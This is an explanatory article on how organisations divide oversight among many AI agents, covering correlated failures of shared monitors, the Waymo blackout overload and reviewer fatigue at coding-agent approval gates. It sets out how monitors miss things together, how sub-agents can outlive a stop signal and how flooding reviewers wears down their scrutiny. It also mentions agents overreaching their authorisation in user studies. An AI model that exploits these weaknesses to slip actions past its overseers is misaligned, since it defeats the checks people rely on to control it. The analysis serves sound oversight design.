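# Dividing oversight among many AI agents, and the failures that shared components cause

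## What overseers do and why failures can coincide

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or controlling a machine. Examples include a program that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again, and the software that drives a robotaxi. Agents make mistakes and occasionally do things nobody authorised, so organisations that run them need overseers. These are people or automated monitors that watch the agents, answer their requests or can stop them. An organisation with many agents rarely has enough overseers to examine everything, so it has to decide how much attention each agent gets. This decision is harder because agents and monitors often run on the same models, servers and accounts, so one fault can disable many agents at once, along with the checks that should have caught it.

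An imaginary software company has forty agents. Thirty write and test code, and ten answer customers' tickets and can issue refunds. Each agent takes about 150 actions a day, for a total of about 6,000. Three human reviewers oversee them with one monitoring model, a language model that reads the log of every action and flags whatever looks wrong. Each reviewer spends six hours a day on review and four minutes on each action, so each can review 90 actions a day, and the three together can review 270.

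Those 270 reviews, plus whatever the monitoring model can read, make up the company's oversight capacity, which is the amount of checking and response its overseers can do in a given time. Coverage is the share of agents, or of their actions, that at least one overseer examines. Coverage is 100% with the monitoring model but 4.5% with people alone, so a coverage figure means little without knowing who did the examining and how carefully.

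### Watching, deciding and stopping

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the responsible people to interpret it and intervene. This definition includes three jobs, which are watching, deciding and stopping. Different overseers can do these jobs, and the jobs fail in different ways.

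Most monitoring is automated because no person can read 6,000 log entries a day. When several agents work on one task, each holds part of the reasoning, so a reviewer can read the complete log without learning why the agents issued a refund. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls on agents, points out that monitoring alone prevents nothing and that agents which monitor other agents run the same risks as the agents they monitor.

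Deciding begins with an escalation, in which an agent or a monitor passes an action or an alert to an overseer for a decision. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a trade-off between the delay and attention that every escalation requires and the risk of an error that nobody can undo when an action goes ahead without one. False alarms use up the same attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. In the fleet of forty, that is about 60 a day, which take up four of the reviewers' eighteen hours. At 5% there would be 300 a day, more than the reviewers could handle even if they had no real faults to review.

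To stop an agent, overseers need authority as well as a mechanism that works. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect. Without these powers, reviewers can approve things but cannot really intervene. If an agent has started sub-agents, they may keep running after it is stopped, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the shutdown signal pass down the chain and that sub-agents expire after a set time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful about emergency switches and rollbacks in general, because some actions are irreversible. For example, stopping an agent does not recover a refund that has already reached the customer's bank.

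### Dividing the capacity

The company has to choose which agents its reviewers look at. Reid and colleagues suggest sorting actions by risk, with automated rules handling those that are low-stakes and reversible, and people reviewing those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-stakes. The ten agents that can issue refunds would then get more human attention than thirty coding agents that work in a test environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar approach, and would let an organisation relax its approval rules for agents that have shown themselves reliable. However, an agent's record can look clean under light review partly because reviewers did not check some of its actions.

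It also has to choose how closely to inspect the actions. If the three reviewers tried to inspect all 6,000, they would have about eleven seconds for each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15 percent over blanket review, with false alarms at 1 percent in both arrangements. The weakness of targeting is that a reviewer is unlikely to see a bad action if the monitoring model does not flag it.

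Oversight also varies in timing. An approval checkpoint holds the agent until a person agrees, live monitoring lets it run while someone watches, and batch review examines the day's work afterwards. Later review takes fewer resources and does not slow the agent, but the damage may already be done. Foster's example is an agent that responds to a fault in a cloud system by buying more and more computing capacity, so the cost shows up only after the agent has overspent its budget. He would put a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a spending cap. The cap would block the purchase whatever the agent proposed, without using any of the reviewers' time.

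The last choice is whether overseers are dedicated or pooled. Dedicated overseers work for only one agent or group of agents. For example, one reviewer might serve the ten ticket agents and two might serve the thirty coding agents. Under pooled oversight, all three serve all forty agents from a common queue. A dedicated ticket reviewer knows the refund rules well, but can have a backlog while the other two reviewers wait for work. A pool spreads the work more evenly across the same staff. However, it handles a surge from all the agents at once badly, because they all wait in the same queue, as Waymo's driverless taxis did for its remote assistants during a blackout. For any arrangement, Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers, rather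 than letting each review become less thorough.

### What agents can share

A planner can't ignore a surge from all forty agents at once as too unlikely. Agents have a lot in common, and a fault in anything they share can affect many of them.

| Shared layer | What one fault there can do |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) | Every agent on that model misreads the same kind of input |
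| Training data | Agents on different models repeat the same misconception |
| Prompts | A badly worded standing instruction sends all ten ticket agents wrong |
| Tools and data sources | An out-of-date database gives every agent the same false balance |
| Credentials | One expired account locks out all the agents that use it; one stolen account exposes everything they can reach |
| Servers and cloud provider | An outage halts the agents, and perhaps the stop button too |
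| The task itself | An ambiguous refund policy trips agents that have nothing else in common |
| The monitor | One blind spot hides the same bad action in all forty agents |

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that systems normally use one model throughout, because using several costs more and makes maintenance harder. Switching some agents to another company's model helps less than one might hope, because different models often have similar architectures and training methods, and overlapping training data, much of it from the same public archives of web pages.

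Some shared components are hard to see because they lie further upstream. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case in which two AI reviewers must both approve a change, and each looks up the facts through a separate interface. If both interfaces query the same database, one bad record is enough to mislead both reviewers, even though the design appears to require two separate faults. Adding reviewers or giving each one a different model does not help when they all depend on that record.

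In reliability engineering, redundancy means using several components for a job that one could do, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Diversity means building those components differently, so that they fail on different occasions. He and Yu's example shows that the components have to differ in the layer where the fault is. Using three different models gives no protection against a corrupted data feed if they all read it. Separate feeds would give some protection, even with three copies of one model, but a defect in that model would still affect all three.

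### Common causes and cascades

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared fault or condition makes several components fail. Reid and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with a hypothetical fraud-detection system of five agents, all adapted from the same base model. Fraudsters find a way of wording transactions that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the payments are legitimate.

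In a cascading failure, a fault in one component causes a fault in the next. The same report describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent reorganises the factory around them, and a logistics agent books the trucks. These three agents do their jobs properly, but with the wrong number.

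The two failures need different fixes. A simple check between forecasting and purchasing, such as a comparison with last year's sales, would have stopped the error from spreading. No check between the five fraud agents would have helped, because they would have failed together even if they had never exchanged a message. A sixth agent set to review them would also have missed the fraud if it ran on the same model.

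How far an error spreads depends on how the agents are connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that deliberately introduced faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 runs. About 3% of tasks still succeeded when agents worked in a sequence or a hierarchy, compared with 53% in a flat arrangement, where the correct information could arrive by another path. Around a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

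In consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found organisations with several agents but hardly any that had deliberately connected them across business functions. The lack of connections limits cascades but not common-cause failures, which can occur even when agents are unconnected.

### What a second monitor is worth

Suppose the company's monitoring model misses a fraction p of harmful actions. The company considers adding a second monitor with the same miss rate, and an alarm from either monitor would send the action to a reviewer. A harmful action would then get past the monitors only if both missed it. How often that happens depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they miss the same actions more often than they would by chance.

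To put a number on it, score each monitor 1 when it misses a harmful action and 0 when it catches it. The probability that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together. That average equals p × p plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance by the variance of one score, which is p(1 − p), gives the correlation, written ρ (rho). So:

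**P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If p is 5% and the monitors are independent (ρ = 0), both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful actions. If ρ is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.425%, for a total of 1.675%, which is 6.7 times as many. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, a single monitor misses 50. Adding an independent second monitor reduces that to two or three, while adding one with ρ = 0.3 reduces it to about 17. At ρ = 1, the second monitor catches none of the 50 that the first one misses.

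The second monitor helps only with actions that the first one misses. On those actions, its miss rate is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is each monitor's overall miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, this rate is the advertised 5%, but with ρ = 0.3 it is 33.5%. A monitor that does very well when tested alone can therefore miss about a third of the actions the company needs it to catch.

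An ordinary shared cause can produce a correlation of this size. He and Yu point out that two reviewers can fail independently in any given state of a shared cause and still have correlated failures overall, because the cause raises both failure rates together. Suppose both monitors read the same log service, and the log is incomplete for 15% of harmful actions. Each monitor independently misses one in three of those actions and none of the rest. Each then misses 5% of harmful actions overall, and both miss 0.15 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 1.67%, which gives a ρ of about 0.3.

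Correlated misses remain a problem even with better monitors. If each monitor misses only 1%, an independent pair misses 0.01%, while a pair with ρ = 0.3 misses about 0.31%, roughly 31 times as many. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which models three agents that vote on an answer, finds a similar pattern on its harder tasks. The strongest agent rarely fails on them, and according to the model, most wrong verdicts occur when the two weaker agents fail on the same task and outvote it.

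A single monitor with a miss rate of 1.675% would do as well as the correlated pair, so the company should compare the price of a second monitor with the price of improving the first to that rate. A second monitor also takes up reviewers' time. If each monitor independently flags 1% of harmless actions, the pair produces about 119 false alarms a day instead of 60, and checking the 119 takes nearly eight of the eighteen review hours.

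In a 1986 experiment, independently written programs failed together far more often than they would have if ρ were zero, and language models' errors coincide too. The company can estimate ρ for a pair of its own monitors by planting known faults among the actions they review and showing both monitors the same faults. Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults in this way to measure what share of them human reviewers catch. The estimate requires many faults. With 1,000, the company would expect two or three joint misses if the monitors were independent and about 17 if ρ were 0.3, a difference that is easy to detect. With 100, it would expect 0.25 and 1.7, so a single joint miss would be weak evidence either way.

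## How a blackout overloaded Waymo's shared pool of remote assistants

A shared cause can also make many agents ask for help at the same time. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated about 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at dark intersections until a remote assistant could confirm that it was safe to cross, and the assistants fell behind on these requests.

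### Who answers when a robotaxi is unsure

Waymo's software drives the car. When it cannot tell how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who may be on another continent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants answer specific requests with advice, which the software can accept or reject. They do not steer or continuously monitor any car or set of cars, so their part in oversight is almost entirely deciding rather than watching.

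They also have little power to move a car. Some of the American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. But according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that nobody had done this outside training, which means nobody did it on the night of the blackout.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The 70 include a US-based Event Response Team that handles collisions and coordinates with emergency services. About half of the assistants work in two centres in the Philippines, and the rest work in one centre in Arizona and one in Michigan, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*.

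These figures date from two months after the blackout. Waymo has since said it improved its staffing for major incidents, so it may have had fewer people on duty in December. The ratio also counts every vehicle in the fleet, including parked or charging ones, so each assistant has fewer than 43 moving cars to serve.

This is pooled oversight, since no assistant is assigned particular cars. Waymo calls its four centres "geographically redundant", which should help if one centre loses its power or its cloud provider, but does not help when all four are working and there are too many requests.

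### What happened on 20 December

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that signals first went dark at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble at them early on. In some cases, though, the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and the car waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual number. Answers slowed down, and some cars stayed at the intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

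Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout began, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It blamed the backlog on a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The post does not give the number of requests or how long cars waited for answers, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded staff capacity.

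Waymo was also slow to release figures on stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a conference with the commission on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. The company claimed that the rest of the information was confidential, then published some of it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that first responders moved two.

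There were nearly two stops for each car, so some accounts were wrong to report the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion unrelated to dark signals. But it treats a fifty-minute stop the same as a two-minute one. Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

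*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff were too busy to record everything, but it acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout itself.

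The queue did not cause all of these problems. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the requests surged, they had to move a Waymo car out of the way themselves.

The surge also affected emergency dispatchers who were trying to report the stalled cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end, the mayor called Waymo's chief executive. At the March hearing, Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow answers on the hotline as well. Six months before the blackout, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

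At first, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular links between the cars and the assistants. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might instead have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's later account points to overload. Its figure of 96% fits slow answers better than lost connections, since most cars eventually drove on. However, all of this evidence comes from Waymo.

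Smith's point about sorting still matters if Waymo's explanation is right. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered the car at the back first would have achieved nothing until someone dealt with the car in front. A queue that treats every car as independent can therefore waste assistants' limited time and make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

### Ten queues or one

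A hypothetical example helps explain why a company would pool its assistants. Ten assistants each need one minute on average to answer a request. Eight requests arrive per minute, at random moments, so the assistants are busy 80% of the time.

Suppose first that each overseer is dedicated to one group of cars, which sends 0.8 requests a minute. If *u* is the share of time that an overseer is busy, the standard formula for the mean wait in such a queue is:

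**mean wait = u / (1 − u) × answer time = 0.8 / 0.2 × 1 minute = 4 minutes**

The wait is long even though every overseer is idle a fifth of the time, because random arrivals sometimes come in bunches and idle overseers do not help busy ones.

In a pool, a request waits only when all ten overseers are busy. The chance of this is about 41%, according to a formula Agner Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. The pool can answer ten requests a minute and receives eight, so it has spare capacity for two. The mean wait over all requests is the chance of waiting divided by this spare capacity, which is 0.41 / 2, or about 0.2 minutes (12 seconds). Pooling the same ten people cuts the mean wait by a factor of twenty.

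But the calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, and a blackout makes many arrive at once. If requests double to 16 a minute for an hour, the pool can still answer only ten a minute, so it ends the hour with a backlog of 360. A car that joins the queue then waits 36 minutes, whichever group it belongs to. When requests return to eight a minute, the backlog shrinks by only two a minute and takes another three hours to clear.

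Separate queues would do no better than the shared pool if requests doubled in every group. Each queue would grow by 0.6 requests a minute, reaching 36 requests and the same 36-minute wait by the end of the hour. The two arrangements differ when a surge hits only some groups.

| Requests during the hour | Wait with one pool | Wait with ten separate queues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal in all ten groups | About 12 seconds | 4 minutes |
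| Double in all ten groups | 36 minutes by the end | 36 minutes by the end |
| Double in two groups, normal in eight | About 2 minutes at most, on average | 36 minutes by the end for the two groups; 4 minutes for the eight |
| Six times normal in two groups, normal in eight | 36 minutes by the end, for everyone | 228 minutes by the end for the two groups; 4 minutes for the eight |

The shared pool can absorb a modest local surge because it can spare two answers a minute for any car that needs them. A larger surge uses up that spare capacity, and cars in cities with working traffic lights then wait as long as those in the blackout. Separate queues would protect the other cities, but cars in the blacked-out city would wait almost four hours, and stopped cars are most likely to block an ambulance there.

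An organisation could pool its overseers in normal times and divide them only when a surge begins. In the last row of the table, eight overseers could form a smaller pool for the eight calm groups, whose mean wait would then be about 17 seconds. The two groups in the blackout would still have two overseers and a wait of 228 minutes, so this arrangement protects the calm groups but does not shorten the longest waits. Shortening those would require more overseers for the two groups or fewer requests from them.

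Waymo's pool is larger than ten, but it can be overloaded in the same way. If each answer took a minute, 70 assistants could handle 70 requests a minute. If 400 cars each sent a request every five minutes, they would send 80 a minute, which is more than the assistants could handle even if they served no other city. The real answer times and request rates are not public.

### Reserves, early stops and fewer questions

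The obvious remedy is to keep more overseers than normal demand requires. In the worked example, the organisation would need at least 17 overseers to keep ahead of 16 requests a minute, and on ordinary days they would be busy less than half the time. Keeping extra staff on call would be cheaper. If ten extra people joined 30 minutes into the surge, the longest wait would be about 11 minutes instead of 36. But they would have to be trained and reachable, and if they lived in the city, the same blackout could prevent them from working.

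Stopping the service early costs less still. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure", apparently not a fault in the cars' software. The company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In the example, the backlog grows from 60 requests after ten minutes to 330 after 55, which is roughly how long Waymo waited between the start of the surge and the suspension.

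Waymo's incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, told the March hearing that the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return also contributed to the delay. However, Waymo had started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power, so it knew well before 5 p.m. that the outage was serious. Even an earlier suspension would have taken time to work, since the cars still had to cross dark intersections on their way to the depot. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had closed.

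The company has also tried to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. Since the blackout, it can mark a whole region as without power, which gives the cars more context and should make them send fewer requests. Hundreds of cars had been sending nearly the same request to remote assistants, and it seems that one answer can now serve many of them.

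But one wrong mark could mislead every car in the region at once. The change also removes a human check, and the effect of losing it can't be judged from Waymo's filing, which omits how often assistants told cars not to cross. Assistants also make mistakes. In a case federal investigators examined, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

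Waymo's other changes are meant to help it react faster. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and the company has introduced a way of ranking problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training. Asked about staffing, its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that Waymo analyses demand and has "dynamic systems" for increasing the supply of assistants. He also said that the assistants' location had made no difference in the blackout, which is plausible, since the delays came from a shortage of free assistants and not from the time data takes to cross the Pacific. But KQED reported that Cooper could not say how many people the company had added for surges, and without that number outsiders cannot work out how large a surge Waymo could now handle.

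### What regulators require

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles about their remote staff and published their answers on 31 March 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), says that all seven refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey wants the figure because it would show how autonomous the cars are. It is also needed to calculate the queue for assistance, since 70 assistants could be nearly idle or nearly overwhelmed depending on how many requests they get.

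The report found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use assistants overseas, and that it did not require them to hold American driving licences. Typical one-way transmission delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies. No federal standards cover where assistants work, what licences they hold or how long transmission delays can be. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

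No American regulator appears to set a ratio of overseers to driverless vehicles, but China has set one. Global Times reported that a transport ministry guideline of December 2023 allows fully autonomous taxis to rely on remote safety staff if the local authorities agree, with at least one person for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty to run all 3,000 of its vehicles at once. The rule may no longer apply everywhere, since Human Progress (2026), a commentary site, says it has loosened. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) describes a stricter proposal, made in September 2026, to put a human behind the wheel of every Waymo, partly to protect drivers' jobs.

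A fixed ratio of assistants to cars is easy to inspect, but it predicts waiting times only roughly, because waits also depend on how often cars need help and for how long. If each car needed help once a week, one assistant for every three cars would be more than necessary. An assistant covering 43 cars would fall behind if each car sent a one-minute request every five minutes, because more than eight requests would arrive each minute and the assistant could answer only one.

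Other proposals tie the requirements to fleet size. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. They argued for this in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters analysis. San Francisco's agencies similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. The city cannot impose these conditions itself, because the state regulates robotaxis.

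California has instead limited waiting time, though only for telephone calls. From 1 July 2026, a state law requires operators to staff a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Separately, on 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic, according to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

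The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it does not shorten the queue of requests from the cars. When the Public Utilities Commission asked whether it should also set a response time for passengers who call customer support, Waymo objected. The company argued that staffing and response times may vary as its fleet grows and its cars learn to solve more problems without people, and that a fixed standard would interfere with these changes.

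## Approval requests from coding agents and the fatigue of the reviewer

Waymo's assistants fell behind because requests came in faster than they could answer them. An overloaded reviewer can instead keep up by approving requests without reading them. The agents then keep working and no backlog forms, so the failure is much harder to notice. Coding agents make this likely, because they can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session.

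At an approval gate, an agent waits for permission before a risky action such as deleting a folder, installing a package or releasing code to customers. Pausing an agent is easy, and most agent frameworks include a way to do it, but choosing which actions should trigger the pause is harder. If too few actions require approval, harmful ones run unchecked, and if too many do, reviewers stop reading the requests. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Automation bias leads people to trust automated output too much, and decision fatigue wears down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. Both can set in long before a reviewer misses a failure that reveals them.

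### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026), an independent researcher, tries to calculate how many actions a gate should escalate. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The set is deliberately difficult and includes 54 ambiguous actions, 23 disguised or adversarial ones, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of packages that the agent can download again.

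Turan also measured how far reviewers agree on what is risky, using three personas played by a language model instead of human reviewers. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Some of this disagreement was built in, because the instructions gave the personas different attitudes to risk, so the 0.52 is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

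The gate gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalates every action whose score reaches a threshold. To compare thresholds, Turan assigned a cost to each outcome:

| Turan's label | Cost if the action runs unasked | Cost if the gate asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

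If an action is either safe or one to block, asking is worthwhile once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%, because 2% of 50, the penalty for running an action that should be blocked, equals the penalty for one interruption. Letting all 125 actions run would incur an average penalty of 14.5 per action, while asking about all of them would incur 0.58. The gate could not separate safe actions from dangerous ones well enough to improve much on 0.58, so the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything. This result depends heavily on the penalty of 50, which Turan chose. The table also assumes that a person who is asked about a dangerous action will stop it.

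Turan drops that assumption in a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability:

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

Here ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the gate did not send them for review or because the reviewer missed them.

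| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More escalation lowers safety here because harmless requests tire the reviewer before later, dangerous ones arrive. An extra request at the end does no damage, since the other reviews are already finished. The formula implies that a reviewer who could sort the whole day's requests and start with the most suspicious would never lose safety by reviewing more of them. Batch review allows this sorting, but an approval gate does not, because each agent is waiting for its answer.

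Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The best rates also can't be assumed to hold for an ordinary fleet, because two-thirds of Turan's 125 actions are dangerous, while in most fleets nearly all actions are harmless. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports 21,840 simulated trials in which every request made the next approval more likely. The ranking of escalation policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, and asking less often helped only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. Attackers could also exploit fatigue by flooding a reviewer with requests.

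### Finding the best rate

A simpler example treats the problem as one of speed. Suppose a group of agents takes 100 actions an hour, and one reviewer answers *n* requests an hour and catches a bad action with probability 0.9 − 0.008*n*. The probability is 82% at ten requests an hour, when the reviewer has six minutes for each, and 10% at 100 an hour, when the reviewer has 36 seconds for each.

If the gate picks actions at random, it sends *n*/100 of the bad ones to the reviewer, so:

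**share of bad actions caught = n/100 × (0.9 − 0.008n)**

The reviewer catches the largest share of bad actions, 25%, at about 56 requests an hour. Asking about all 100 actions reduces that share to 10%.

A useful gate selects bad actions better than chance. Suppose it ranks actions by how suspicious they look, and the top *n* include a fraction √(*n*/100) of the bad ones, so that the top 25 include half of them. The best rate is then about 38 requests an hour, at which the reviewer catches 37% of all bad actions.

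| Requests per hour | Chance of catching a bad action under review | Share of all bad actions caught, random gate | Share of all bad actions caught, ranking gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 8% | 26% |
| 20 | 74% | 15% | 33% |
| 38 | 60% | 23% | 37% |
| 56 | 45% | 25% | 34% |
| 80 | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

So in this example the better gate should send requests less often. The organisation does not need to find the exact best rate, since any rate between 20 and 56 requests an hour catches at least 33% with the ranking gate. A second reviewer who took half the requests would raise the best rate to 75 an hour and the share caught to 52%, which is well short of double the share caught with one reviewer.

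### How people answer the requests

The largest experiment on real people comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

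The drop is consistent with fatigue, although testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may explain part of it. Even early in a session, testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect. If nobody had tired, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own work may do better.

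Another experiment suggests that asking less often is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for whether the agent could take each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, freely, only after asking, or never.

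People who set rules got 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who approved each action, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they often approved the agent's requests. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their group.

Yan's counts imply that the rule-setters blocked about 40% of the overreach and the people asked to approve each action blocked about 60%, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two experiments differ in many ways. Yan's participants judged everyday actions, more than a third of which were bad, whereas the requests developers see are mostly harmless and harder to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single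 line.

A raw command may not show the reviewer what it will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

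In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so this rate does not prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

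Stronger evidence comes from how often users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests, and only three said they read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent's approval record is therefore a poor reason to give it more freedom.

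### What developers do instead of watching

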